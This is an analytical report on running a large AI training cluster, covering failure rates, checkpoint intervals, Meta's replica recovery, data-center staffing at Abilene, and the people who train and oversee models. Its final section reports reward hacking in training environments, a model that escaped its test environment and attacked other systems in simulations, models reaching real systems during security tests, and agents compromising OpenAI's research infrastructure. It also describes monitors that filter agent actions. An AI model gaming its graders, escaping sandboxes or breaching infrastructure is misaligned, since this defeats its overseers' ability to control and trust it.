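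If one server in the example cluster takes 25 percent longer than the others over each step, every step takes 25 percent longer, and the cluster's output falls by a fifth, equal to the work of 2,500 servers. Removing the slow server from the job is better than keeping it, even without a spare, provided that the job can run with fewer servers.

Slow machines are hard to find because they often produce no error message. At ByteDance, one defective GPU once froze communication across a whole job, and no machine reported a fault. The software ended the job ten minutes later. Engineers reproduced the problem only after running a test program on several machines for more than six hours. In Lablup's cluster, operators noticed slow servers only by comparing the speed of different training runs. They kept suspect servers out of large jobs, and three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of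 these exclusions.

Lablup cites two studies of how common slowdowns are. Wu and colleagues found that 59 percent of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had slow components, which delayed completion by an average of 35 percent. Lin and colleagues found slowdowns in 42.5 percent of jobs, which wasted 10.4 percent of all GPU hours, but they attributed most of the slowdowns to uneven division of the work and pauses in the software rather than hardware.

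Network links can also slow down without breaking. Ferrero and colleagues cite a figure that slowdowns from congestion last 72 minutes on average, and hardware faults can last much longer. They propose measuring the links during training and sending data around the slow ones. In their simulations, training ran up to five times as fast this way as it did with the routes unchanged, but they tested the complete system on only eight GPUs.

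### Meta's 100,000-GPU case

In the largest published case, Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a synchronous job on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes and take up to 10 minutes to recover from each. If every recovery took the full 10 minutes, the job would make progress for 8 of every 18 minutes, an effective training time of 44 percent. Their 32,000-GPU job achieved 95 to 97 percent.

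Recovery takes longer on a larger cluster because some of its steps involve every GPU:

1. The system finds a replacement server. This can take five minutes if the whole job has to go back to the scheduler, and much less if spares are waiting.
2. All GPUs set up their connections to one another again. This took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.
3. The servers start their software, check their health and load the checkpoint. The time for this hardly grew with size.
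4. The job runs its first training step, which can take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds because the software has to prepare data and compile code.

Meta could not afford to repeat these tests at full scale, so the exact times are uncertain.

The 18-minute gap does not follow from the failure rate that Salpekar and colleagues report. With eight GPUs per server, 100,000 GPUs are 12,500 servers, and 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day means one interruption every 50 minutes. An 18-minute gap requires a rate of 6.4. The paper does not explain the difference, and it describes the 18 minutes as an estimate in one passage and as production data in another. The rate of 6.5 from Meta's older A100 cluster would give 18 minutes on 98,304 GPUs, so Salpekar and colleagues may have used that figure, but they do not mention it.

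With a failure every 50 minutes and the same 10-minute recovery, effective training time would be 80 percent instead of 44 percent. Synchronous training at this scale would still be wasteful, but much less so than the published figure suggests.

Subtracting 10 from 18 also assumes that failures arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random, some strike during a recovery and force it to start again. The job is making progress at a given moment only if no failure has occurred in the previous ten minutes. The chance of that is e^(−10/18), or 57 percent. For an average gap of 50 minutes, the same calculation gives 82 percent and subtraction gives 80 percent, so subtraction is accurate enough when failures are far apart.

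This calculation also indicates how large a synchronous job can usefully become. Adding servers increases total output only until the gap between failures is as short as the recovery time. After that, the stops caused by each new server lose more work than the server adds. With a 10-minute recovery, the limit is about 500,000 accelerators at the rate of 2.3, and 180,000 at the rate that produces the 18-minute gap. The real limits would be lower, since recovery takes longer on larger clusters.

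### How often to save

Meta's 44 percent covers only the time needed to restart. The job also has to repeat the work it did after the last checkpoint, and saving checkpoints takes time. Saving more often takes more time but leaves less work to repeat.

Let S be the time for which a save holds up the job, T the interval between saves and G the gap between failures. Saving takes a share S/T of the time. A failure strikes on average halfway between two saves and destroys T/2 of work, so repeated work takes a share T/(2G). The sum of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

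T = √(2 × S × G).

Engineers call this the Young–Daly rule. If a save takes 30 seconds and failures come 18 minutes apart on average, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 0.5 × 18), or about 4 minutes. Saving and repeating lost work would then each take about 12 percent of the time. If failures come 50 minutes apart, the best interval is about 7 minutes, and each would take about 7 percent.

Kokolis and colleagues combine these costs with the restart time R:

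effective training time ≈ (1 − (R + T/2)/G) / (1 + S/T).

The formula matched simulations of jobs on as many as 8,000 GPUs to within about 5 percent. It gives 68 percent for the example cluster with a 50-minute gap, a 10-minute restart and 30-second saves. It gives about 29 percent with an 18-minute gap, but that estimate is unreliable because the formula assumes that restarts are short compared with the gap.

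Young published the rule in 1974, and engineers still use it. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), which describes the Chinese model Ling-1T, derives the same rule independently and reports saving every 48 minutes. That interval would suit a job with one failure a day and a 48-second save. *Leto* (2026), a proposal for faster recovery, extends the rule to jobs that can recover from some failures without a checkpoint. The extended rule counts only the failures that do need a checkpoint. If software handles three quarters of all failures, the average time between the remaining ones becomes four times as long, and the best interval between saves doubles.

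The rule assumes the operator notices a failure immediately. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) shows that the best interval between saves is longer when detection is slow. It also notes that large systems now do most of the saving in the background, so a save that takes minutes may delay the job by only seconds. For the example cluster, cutting this delay from 30 seconds to 5 would shorten the best interval to about 3 minutes and raise effective training time from 68 to 75 percent.

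Missing the best interval between saves wastes little time when failures are rare. Lablup calculated an optimum of 45 minutes for the main phase of its customer's training, based on an 18-second save and a 56-hour gap between failures. The customer saved every 134 minutes, about three times as long. Saving and repeated work took up 2.2 percent of the time, compared with 1.3 percent at the optimum. Each failure still destroyed an average of 59 minutes of work, and loading the data and checkpoint for a restart took another 33 minutes on average.

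ByteDance has nearly removed the trade-off between saving often and training quickly. Wan and colleagues describe a system that saves after every training step and slows training by less than 0.9 percent. It keeps backups on other machines, chosen so that one fault is unlikely to destroy both the original and the backup. A restarted job does not have to fetch its data from distant storage. ByteDance also keeps spare machines ready and automates much of the diagnosis. A three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent 97 percent of its time training effectively. That cluster was a tenth the size of Meta's, so the result does not show that the same methods would be enough for 100,000 GPUs.

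### Training through a failure

Meta handles the long recovery by letting most of the cluster keep working. Salpekar and colleagues divide the GPUs into groups called replicas. Each replica holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on a different part of the data. Their test used 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each, spread across four buildings.

In normal operation, each replica processes its data for about 20 seconds and calculates a gradient, a list of proposed changes to the model's internal numbers. The replicas add up their gradients and all apply the same total, which keeps the copies identical. When a GPU fails, the process is as follows:

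1. The other replicas wait for the failed one's gradient until a 60-second time limit expires, then drop it from the exchange.
2. Within each remaining replica, the GPUs check that all of them received the full total. If they did, they apply it and move on. If not, they repeat the step.
3. The 11 remaining replicas continue training with eleven twelfths of the cluster's normal output. Meanwhile, the failed replica gets a new server and restarts its 8,192 GPUs.
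4. The restarted replica copies the current model from the working replicas while they train the next step. At the end of that step it contributes a gradient of zero and receives the total from the others.
5. It now has the same model as the other replicas and takes part in the following step as usual.

The zero gradient lets the replica catch up without making the others wait. The replica does not need to repeat the work it missed because the total already contains the results.

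Standard communication software requires a fixed list of participants, so Meta wrote its own for communication between replicas. Smaller replicas would reduce the capacity lost in each failure, but every replica needs enough memory for the whole model. Meta has settled on 10 to 20 replicas.

Meta calculates that the method raises effective training time from 44 to 80 percent. Of every 18 minutes, the whole cluster is stopped for 3, runs with 11 replicas for 7 and runs normally for 8. (The published formula has 11/18 where it needs 11/12, but the result of 80 percent is correct.)

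Only part of this estimate comes from measurements. In one short test on 98,000 H100 GPUs, Meta's engineers deliberately shut down a replica and later brought it back. The shutdown stopped the cluster for about 3 minutes, after which the remaining GPUs ran at normal speed. Bringing the replica back delayed the cluster by another 100 seconds, for a total of about 4.7 minutes.

The 3 minutes in the calculation depends on fixes that Meta made after the test. During the test, a system that prevents sudden changes in power use added 45 seconds to the stop, and a bug added another 45. Without those extra 90 seconds, the two delays should total about 3 minutes, but Meta had not yet repeated the test. With the delays from the test, effective training time would be 72 percent. The 18-minute gap is also an estimate. If the gap were 50 minutes, effective training time would be 90 percent with the delays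 from the test and 93 percent with the shorter ones.

The method uses less data in some training steps than in others, and it is also unclear whether this harms the model. Meta tested this on 256 GPUs with much smaller models. Removing as many as three replicas at once caused temporary fluctuations but did not visibly change the final quality. Meta considers this good evidence because companies routinely choose training settings through small experiments, but no one has compared two complete runs at full scale.

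### The price of lost time

The example cluster's hardware and electricity cost $1.25 per accelerator-hour, or about $2,080 a minute for the whole cluster. A ten-minute stop wastes about $20,800. Microsoft's team mentions that a job on new hardware could take six hours to recover. That delay would waste about $750,000.

The table gives the yearly loss if the cluster trains synchronously all year. It uses Meta's method and leaves out saving and repeated work.

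| Recovery method | Failure every 50 minutes | Failure every 18 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole job stops for 10 minutes | 20% lost, $218 million | 56% lost, $607 million |
| Meta's replicas, delays from the test | 10% lost, $111 million | 28% lost, $310 million |
| Meta's replicas, delays expected after repairs | 7% lost, $78 million | 20% lost, $217 million |

Saving checkpoints and repeating lost work would add to these amounts, mostly in the top row. If each save takes 30 seconds and saves are 50 minutes apart, a job that stops completely at each failure would lose 32 percent of its time, or $348 million a year. Meta's replicas depend much less on saved checkpoints because a restarted replica copies the model from the others.

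Slowdowns could cost as much as stops. If the example cluster lost 10.4 percent of its accelerator-hours to slowdowns, as in the study by Lin and colleagues, the cost would be $114 million a year. Much of that would come from software rather than faulty machines, so the budget leaves it out.

A cluster used only for inference would lose far less. At the rate of 2.3, it would have about 10,500 failures a year. If each failure takes one server out of service for 12 to 116 hours, the yearly loss would be $1 million to $12 million.

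The budget assumes a training cluster with a failure every 50 minutes that uses Meta's replicas, with the delays from the test:

| Item | Yearly cost | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement hardware | $1.0 billion | $0.83 billion to $1.67 billion |
| Electricity | $92 million | $55 million to $131 million |
| Time lost to failures (already included in the lines above) | $110 million | $78 million to $607 million |

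The $110 million is the part of the $1.09 billion that produces no training progress, so the owner does not pay it on top of the other two lines. It raises the cost of a useful accelerator-hour from $1.25 to $1.39. If the whole job stopped for ten minutes at every failure, that cost would be $1.56 with failures every 50 minutes and $2.80 with failures every 18 minutes.

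## Counting the people who work at the data center

The example cluster has about 10,500 failures a year at the rate used in the budget. Software can fix some of them by restarting a machine, but a technician has to replace a broken GPU or a damaged cable by hand. Other people keep the power and cooling running, guard the site and receive new machines.

### Roles and shifts

A large AI data center needs these workers on site:

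- Server technicians replace failed parts, test repaired machines and install new ones.
- Facilities engineers look after the electrical and cooling systems. During a shift they make rounds of the equipment, watch the building's control system and respond to alarms. They also service the generators and backup power.
- Network technicians find and replace faulty cables and switches.
- Security guards control who enters, day and night.
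- Logistics staff receive shipments, order parts and keep track of stock.
- Managers and coordinators plan the work, set budgets and schedule contractors.
- Contractors from equipment makers visit to service their own products, usually with a member of staff as escort.

When Oracle was hiring for its data center in Abilene, Texas, in 2025, Data Center Dynamics found at least 35 openings for technicians. Oracle was also hiring a senior operations manager, three site leads and a physical security manager.

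Some of these jobs are posts, meaning that someone has to be present at every hour of the week. A week has 168 hours, so at 40 hours each, one post takes at least 4.2 people. The real number is higher because people take leave, fall ill and attend training. Van Loo (2015), in *Proper Data Center Staffing is Key to Reliable Operations*, gives a method that allows for this:

people needed = hours of work per year ÷ productive hours per person per year.

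Staffing one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. If each person is paid for 2,080 hours and spends 330 of them on leave, illness and training, 1,750 productive hours remain, so the post needs five people. Longer shifts hardly change this number, because with 12-hour shifts a post needs two people a day instead of three, but each person works fewer days.

The same formula gives the staff needed for repairs. If each of the example cluster's 10,500 failures took four hours of manual work, the total would be 42,000 hours a year, or 24 people. That estimate is high, since many failures need no manual repair. Van Loo, who worked for the Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centers and advises their operators, also notes that rounds and alarms rarely fill a whole shift. The people on shift can therefore do much of the maintenance, which lowers the total staff needed.

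Sources disagree on how many facilities engineers a shift needs. Van Loo recommends at least one or two qualified operators at all hours for critical sites. Mission Critical Magazine recommends at least two, because electrical work and work at heights or in confined spaces are unsafe to do alone. In its sample schedule, nine people fill the two posts around the clock and a tenth covers absences. A manager, a supervisor, two coordinators and an assistant bring the total to 15 people for power and cooling alone, even at a fairly small data center.

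### How many people work at Abilene

The Stargate campus in Abilene has eight buildings, finished or under construction, with a planned capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. Crusoe is building it, and Oracle runs the computers for OpenAI. Published figures for its permanent staff range from 57 to nearly 1,700.

The lower figures come from early 2025, when Bloomberg News reported on the city's documents and asked the developers about their plans. Oracle supplied the higher ones in a fact sheet (Oracle, 2025), an executive's article titled *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* (Pitcock, 2026), and a forecast quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (2026).

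| Who gave the figure | Date | Permanent jobs | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| City agreement with the developers | Reported January 2025 | At least 57 | Minimum number of full-time jobs |
| Development Corporation of Abilene | January 2025 | 100 | "High-skilled" jobs from the first phase |
| Crusoe | January 2025 | Over 100 | Technicians, turbine operators and maintenance workers |
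| Oracle | September 2025 | Nearly 1,700 | The campus and a planned expansion nearby |
| Oracle | March 2026 | Over 1,000 | A typical Oracle site as it grows |
| Oracle | August 2026 | 1,000 | The completed campus |

The 57 jobs are a legal minimum, in a deal that gives the project an 85 percent discount on city property tax. A developer has good reason to promise few jobs in such a deal, since it might lose the discount if it fell short. According to Quartz, a job counts if it provides at least 1,600 hours of work a year, health benefits and at least 110 percent of the county's average manufacturing wage. The real staff of the finished site must be far larger than 57, because 57 people could keep only 11 posts filled around the clock, little more than one per building, including guards.

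The two figures of about 100 are more realistic, but they probably cover only part of the work. Crusoe described the first phase as a 200-megawatt data center. If staff rose in proportion to power, 100 people there would become 600 at the full 1.2 gigawatts. Crusoe's figure may also leave out Oracle employees who look after the servers. But it includes turbine operators for the site's gas plant, who at most data centers would work for a power company.

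Oracle's forecast of 1,700 workers is out of date because it included a 600-megawatt expansion that Oracle and OpenAI later dropped. *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (WTOP News, 2026) reports that Microsoft then agreed to take two new buildings next to the campus. Reducing the 1,700 in proportion to the lost power gives about 1,130, close to the 1,000 that Oracle forecast in August 2026. The two figures are therefore consistent, but both are forecasts by a company that benefits from a high number. *Oracle co-CEO says tech made a ‘classic mistake’ selling data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that US voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures and that Oracle's co-chief executive wants the industry to win towns over by hiring local people.

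Other companies promise fewer jobs. *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026) gives forecasts of over 300 jobs for Meta's site in El Paso and "hundreds" for a 2-gigawatt Microsoft project in Pecos, Texas. The labor data company Lightcast (2026) reviewed several economic reports and found a usual range of 50 to 400 jobs per site. Oracle's sites are unusually large, which explains some of the difference, but the Pecos project is even larger.

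There seems to be no public headcount for Abilene in 2026. A count from March would not show the final number, because only two of the eight buildings were complete then. People Matters' *Oracle cuts jobs at Abilene data centre tied to OpenAI's Stargate project* describes layoffs there based on employees' posts, but gives no numbers. The closest available count is from Microsoft, which employed 325 people across all its Texas data centers, according to a report it published in 2024. It expected to have 791 employees and contractors at those centers by the end of 2026. A reasonable estimate for the completed Abilene campus is several hundred to a thousand people.

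### Does a larger site need fewer people per megawatt?

Dividing a data center's number of workers by its power makes sites of different sizes comparable. Virginia has the most data centers of any US state, and Food & Water Watch's *Artificial Jobs* (2026) estimates that about 7,600 people worked in them in 2024.

| Site or group | People | Megawatts | People per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Virginia data centers, 2024 | 7,600 (estimate) | 5,050 | 1.5 |
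| Virginia, capacity added in 2023 and 2024 | 2,148 | 1,910 | 1.1 |
| Abilene, first phase | 100 (forecast) | 200 | 0.5 |
| Abilene, complete | 1,000 (forecast) | 1,200 | 0.8 |
| Abilene with the dropped expansion | 1,700 (forecast) | 1,800 | 0.9 |
| Microsoft, Pecos | "Hundreds" (forecast) | 2,000 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Abilene, legal minimum | 57 | 1,200 | 0.05 |

Food & Water Watch campaigns for a national halt to data center construction, so it has an interest in low job figures. An industry group in Virginia counted 12,140 jobs through 2023, or about 2.4 per megawatt of 2024 capacity. Food & Water Watch objects that this count probably includes other technology businesses in the same official category, such as cybersecurity firms. But its own figure for recent additions also includes every new job in that category, so the true ratio for new capacity in Virginia is probably below 1.1 jobs per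 megawatt.

The number of workers per megawatt should fall as sites grow. If a fairly small data center of 10 megawatts has 15 people looking after power and cooling, that is 1.5 per megawatt, but the same 15 people at a 150-megawatt site would be only 0.1 per megawatt. Repairs increase with the number of machines, so the ratio should level off once a site is large.

The published figures fit this pattern but do not prove it. The large sites in the table have lower ratios than Virginia as a whole, but Oracle's forecasts show no further fall between 1.2 and 1.8 gigawatts. The large sites are also newer, and a megawatt runs at least 40 percent fewer GB200s than accelerators like those in the example cluster, so each megawatt has fewer machines to repair. Staff per megawatt could therefore fall by more than a third even if staff per accelerator stayed the same.

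### Hiring and training

Operators have trouble filling these jobs. In the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), 53 percent of operators reported difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46 percent in 2025. The increase is statistically significant, but the 2024 figure was 51 percent, so most of the rise reverses an earlier fall. A third of operators said other employers, mostly competitors in the same industry, had hired away their staff.

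Operators most often reported skills gaps in electrical work and in junior or mid-level operations, at 38 percent each. The electrical share has risen by 13 percentage points since 2023. Donnellan and colleagues attribute the increase to the construction of very large data centers when many regions already have too few electricians.

Of the 801 owners and operators who answered at least one question, 607 answered the one on hiring. They work in many industries and countries, and only about one in seven had any racks above 50 kilowatts, so the results describe ordinary data centers better than AI ones. The percentages count organizations with a problem of any size, so they don't show how many jobs are vacant or what share of staff leave each year. The Uptime Institute sells training and advice to these operators, so it has some interest in drawing attention to shortages.

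Uptime Institute's *Survey highlights industry staffing crisis* (2025) describes a smaller survey of 318 respondents, which found that junior operators have the highest turnover. Companies that run data centers for their own use were more than five times as likely as those that rent out space to have lost someone with over ten years' experience. Many of these experienced workers are probably retiring, and they would have trained the newcomers.

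Technicians need extra skills to work on liquid-cooled racks, because they may have to disconnect coolant lines before removing a server and check for leaks afterwards. Donnellan and colleagues mention that AI sites need new skills to handle the greater heat, but they do not measure how long these skills take to learn. Oracle supports a 12-week course for data center technicians, mainly for veterans, and trains other recruits in working data centers. Pitcock does not say how much of the training covers liquid cooling. Twelve weeks is a fair estimate of the time needed to train for a first job, but not to learn to run a high-voltage electrical system.

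A full shift may include no one with the experience to deal with an emergency. Van Loo describes a data center with two or three people on duty at all hours, more than at most sites he saw. Only two people on the whole staff were qualified to operate the equipment, and the others had to call for help whenever they found a fault.

### Staff cost for the example cluster

The following staff list for the example cluster uses five people per post. The number of posts is an assumption.

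| Role | Basis | People |
|---|---|---|
| Server technicians for repairs | 6 posts | 30 |
| Server technicians for new machines | 2,500 servers a year, 7 hours each | 10 |
| Facilities engineers on shift | 4 posts | 20 |
| Facilities engineers for daytime maintenance | Day shift | 10 |
| Network technicians | 1 post and 5 people by day | 10 |
| Security guards | 5 posts | 25 |
| Logistics staff | Day shift | 5 |
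| Managers, coordinators and assistants | Day shift | 10 |
| Total | 16 posts and 40 people by day | 120 |

At three in the morning, 16 of the 120 people would be at work, including five guards. A staff of 120 is 0.8 people per megawatt, the same as Oracle's forecast for Abilene. The ratio for Abilene's first phase would give 75 people, and the ratio for Virginia would give 225.

Investment per job provides a separate check. Meta's El Paso project comes to one permanent job for every $33 million invested, and Food & Water Watch calculates one for every $54 million in Virginia since 2020. The example cluster and its building cost about $7 billion, which implies 130 to 210 jobs at those rates. The comparison is rough because some of these investment totals may leave out the chips.

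Pay is harder to establish. The Abilene agreement requires an average wage of at least $57,600 for the guaranteed jobs. At the upper end, Quartz cites median pay of $130,390 for computer network architects in the United States. An average of $77,000, plus 30 percent for benefits and payroll taxes, would come to about $100,000 per person, or $12 million a year for 120 people.

| Item | Yearly cost | Plausible range |
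|---|---|---|
| Replacement hardware | $1.0 billion | $0.83 billion to $1.67 billion |
| Electricity | $92 million | $55 million to $131 million |
| Staff on site | $12 million | $6 million to $38 million |
| Time lost to failures (already included in the first two lines) | $110 million | $78 million to $607 million |

The low estimate assumes 75 people at the Abilene wage, and the high estimate assumes 225 people, each earning as much as a network architect. Even the high estimate is less than 4 percent of the replacement bill, and the central estimate is about 1 percent. Visiting contractors would add to the cost, but owners usually pay them through service contracts, so that cost belongs under repairs.

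Van Loo wrote in 2015 that staff is one of the largest expenses in a data center's operating budget, and possibly the largest. That is compatible with these figures, because an operating budget leaves out the cost of buying computers. He was also describing ordinary data centers, whose machines cost much less per megawatt.

### Why a small wage bill can hide a large dependence

The staff's share of the budget doesn't measure how much the owner would lose without them. If all 120 people left, the example cluster's yearly bill would fall by about 1 percent, but broken servers would stay broken, and an unrepaired cooling failure could stop the whole cluster.

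Abilene has already had a cooling failure of this kind. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* reports that winter weather disrupted the liquid cooling equipment and took several buildings offline for days. The example cluster's hardware and electricity cost about $3 million a day, so four days without output would waste as much as its site staff cost in a year.

The Uptime Institute's records give some idea of how often staff prevent such losses. Van Loo credits proper maintenance and technicians who noticed a problem in time with preventing 42 percent of the incidents that data centers avoided, and spare equipment that took over with preventing 38 percent. But he also traces 39 percent of the incidents that did occur to operations, including mistakes by people who were tired or did not know the system. A site without people would avoid those mistakes, but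 it would also have no staff to prevent other incidents. Since Van Loo gives only percentages, the net effect is unknown.

Replacing every person on site would save at most $12 million a year, before the cost of the robots, so saving on wages is a weak reason to automate this work. Difficulty in hiring is a stronger one. If no one else could do the work, the owner would lose less by paying each of the 120 people $1 million a year than by wasting $1.09 billion worth of hardware and electricity.

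## Counting the people who build, correct and supervise the AI from elsewhere

The 120 people at the example cluster keep its machines running, but people elsewhere decide what the machines compute. Engineers write and repair the software, contractors produce data for training the models, and other staff test the models and deal with misuse. Some AI products also need people to step in when the system gets stuck. The size of these groups depends more on the number of models, users and risks than on the number of chips.

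### Engineers on call

An on-call engineer has to respond at any hour when software fails. Monitoring programs send an alert if, for example, a training job stops making progress or users wait too long for answers. The engineer looks for the cause and may undo a recent change, move the work to other machines or wake a colleague who knows that part of the system better.

Software can restart a job after many of the example cluster's 10,500 yearly failures, but someone usually has to correct a bug in the program itself. If bugs cause 7.1 percent of the failures, as in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, they stop jobs about 750 times a year, or twice a day. Keeping one engineer on duty at all hours would probably be enough to handle them, and that takes five people.

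Few engineers know the network, the storage system, the training program and the service for users equally well, so each needs its own rota. Keeping someone awake on all four rotas at all times would take 20 people. A new product often needs another rota, but adding identical servers only brings more alerts.

AI has already reduced some of the routine support that engineers give one another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours several teams held for researchers with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal support channels also fell. Both mostly handle daytime questions from colleagues, so the declines don't show how many engineers OpenAI still needs for emergencies.

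### People who write and grade training data

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of existing text. The people who wrote that text are not on any payroll. Prospect's *What happens when AI trains itself?* (2023) notes that Wikipedia ranked second among the websites in one widely used collection. To turn the resulting model into a useful assistant, developers have traditionally needed paid human work:

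1. People write good answers to typical requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
2. The model produces two answers to the same request, and a human rater chooses the better one.
3. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score.
4. The main model writes many new answers. The reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

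In a common version of step 3, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of 2 points gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible. The reward model can then grade millions of answers that no person has read, so the amount of rating work depends on how many new skills the developer wants to teach, and hardly at all on the number of users.

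This kind of rating is cheap. Prospect reports pay of $14 an hour for raters in the United States, and as little as $1.20 an hour for image labelers in countries such as Kenya and Nepal. A hundred thousand comparisons at five minutes each take 8,333 hours, or about a year's work for five people. At $14 an hour, the work costs $117,000, which is less than the cost of hardware and electricity for the example cluster for one hour.

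As their models improve, developers need doctors, mathematicians and programmers, because many ordinary raters who can judge which answer sounds friendlier cannot tell whether a proof or a diagnosis is correct. If experts wrote 20,000 difficult tasks at ten hours each and an assumed $100 an hour, the work would cost $20 million, about 170 times as much as the simple comparisons, and occupy 114 people for a year. The hourly rates from 2023 are therefore a poor guide to what training data costs now.

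For some tasks, a program can grade the model's work by running code to see whether it works or by comparing an answer with a known result. An expert prepares the task and the test once, and the model can then attempt the task thousands of times without a human rater. Developers call such a task, together with its grading program, a reinforcement learning environment.

Automatic grading creates new work for people, who have to check the graders because a model may find a way to score well without doing the task, a fault known as reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could check them, and a person had to decide about every environment that the automatic review flagged. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its environments for about a month, during which it flagged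 over 10 percent of them for reward hacking, broken tasks or other faults. Human reviewers also dismissed some real problems as false alarms.

Such mistakes can affect how a model behaves in general. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It misbehaved less before this training. Finding mistakes late also costs money. In February 2026, Anthropic threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model because of reward hacking. Three days of hardware and electricity for the example cluster cost $9 million.

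### Testers, reviewers and incident staff

Before a release, people test what a model can do and whether it behaves dangerously. Testing grows with the number of models and their abilities, and a model that can break into computers also needs a more secure test environment. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained access to real computer systems during security tests because an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The company now asks its partners to check that the test environment is isolated before every test, and to let the model try to escape beforehand under close human supervision.

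Some of the testers work for other organizations, so a company's headcount doesn't include them. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators and give them access comparable to its employees'.

Misuse review and monitoring grow with use. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks by themselves, were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. One automatic monitor checks each action before the agent takes it. That month it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked one in 47,000, or roughly 700 a day. A second monitor checks completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Further automatic review reduces these to about 50 cases that people examine.

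The filtering saves a great deal of labor. If people spent ten minutes on each of the 100,000 transcripts, Anthropic would need about 500 reviewers. Six can spend four hours on each of the 50 cases that remain after filtering. But they can judge only the cases the software passes on, so whether six are enough depends on how many serious cases it misses, and a count of flagged transcripts does not measure that.

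When a risk becomes urgent, a company may move staff from other work. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers to security and safeguards. Its product teams stopped work on most new features. The effort began in early April, before the July disclosures, and most teams had met their targets by early summer. It is evidence of how much labor more capable models can require, but not of permanent hiring in response to the incidents. For the period after July, Anthropic lists new monitoring software, stronger isolation and new rules for partners, but gives no staff numbers.

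Incidents can also stop the machines. On July 20, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down the service it used to run training tasks. It later restored the service with more restrictions, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Leaving the example cluster idle for two weeks would cost $42 million.

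The actual loss from restrictions can be much smaller, because the chips can do other work. In August, OpenAI limited where its Astra model could run. The computing used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2 percent in a week, but OpenAI reports that work on other models offset about 85 percent of the drop.

### Remote help for a system that is stuck

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, provides the clearest numbers on human help for a deployed AI system. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one assistant for every 43 vehicles.

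The ratio of vehicles to assistants depends on which vehicles and assistants are counted. Filling 70 posts around the clock takes about 350 people, at five per post, so Waymo and its contractors probably employed one assistant for every nine vehicles. Many of the 3,000 vehicles were parked or charging at any moment. The fleet drove over four million miles a week. At an assumed average of 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 vehicles were moving at a time, or 23 for each assistant on duty.

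According to Waymo's letter to US Senator Ed Markey, which his office published with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), the assistants respond when a vehicle requests help with an ambiguous situation, and they do not watch the vehicles continuously. The software assigns each request to a free assistant with the right training. The assistant may check whether the car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. The vehicle can reject the suggestion, and in most cases it resolves the question before the assistant answers. A senior team in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing.

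A driver has to steer and brake in time to avoid a crash, while Waymo's assistants give advice and the vehicle keeps control throughout. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but had never used it outside training. Tesla lets its operators drive a vehicle directly as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour.

This division of work saves most of the labor of driving. The 70 assistants provide 11,760 hours of cover a week, or less than two minutes for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides. Human drivers would need about 267,000 hours to drive the same distance at 15 miles an hour, about 23 times as many.

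The number of assistants needed is

vehicles moving × hours of help per vehicle-hour ÷ share of time an assistant is busy.

If Waymo's assistants are busy half the time, each moving vehicle uses about 1.3 minutes of help an hour. If the fleet doubles and each vehicle needs half as much help, the number of assistants stays the same. Waymo says requests per mile have fallen substantially, but gives no rate. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies Markey questioned disclosed how often their assistants intervene. Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026) puts the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles by October. At February's ratio of assistants to vehicles, that fleet would need 93 to 105 assistants on duty, and fewer if the rate of requests has kept falling.

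A vehicle that gets no answer may still be safe. Interiano writes that a driverless Aurora truck would make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. Without assistants, a fleet could therefore remain safe but lose stopped vehicles from service until someone collected them. Waymo also describes the assistants as a small part of its support staff, which includes mechanics, cleaners and electricians.

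Other products have needed far more human help than their customers realized. Sims recalls in *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines* that workers in the Philippines oversaw most orders in Presto Automation's supposedly automatic drive-through system. (Sims later corrected the article's original description of Waymo's assistants as taking control of the cars.) If a person has to check most orders, doubling the number of customers nearly doubles the staff needed. A claim that a system works by itself should therefore include how much human help it needs per ride, order or task.

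### What these people cost

The staff elsewhere cost far more than the 120 people on site. The example cluster's hardware, electricity and site staff cost $1.1 billion a year. Computing made up 54 to 62 percent of spending at the AI companies in Epoch AI's breakdown. If a company spent in the same proportions and this cluster was its only computing, it would spend another $680 million to $940 million a year on everything else.

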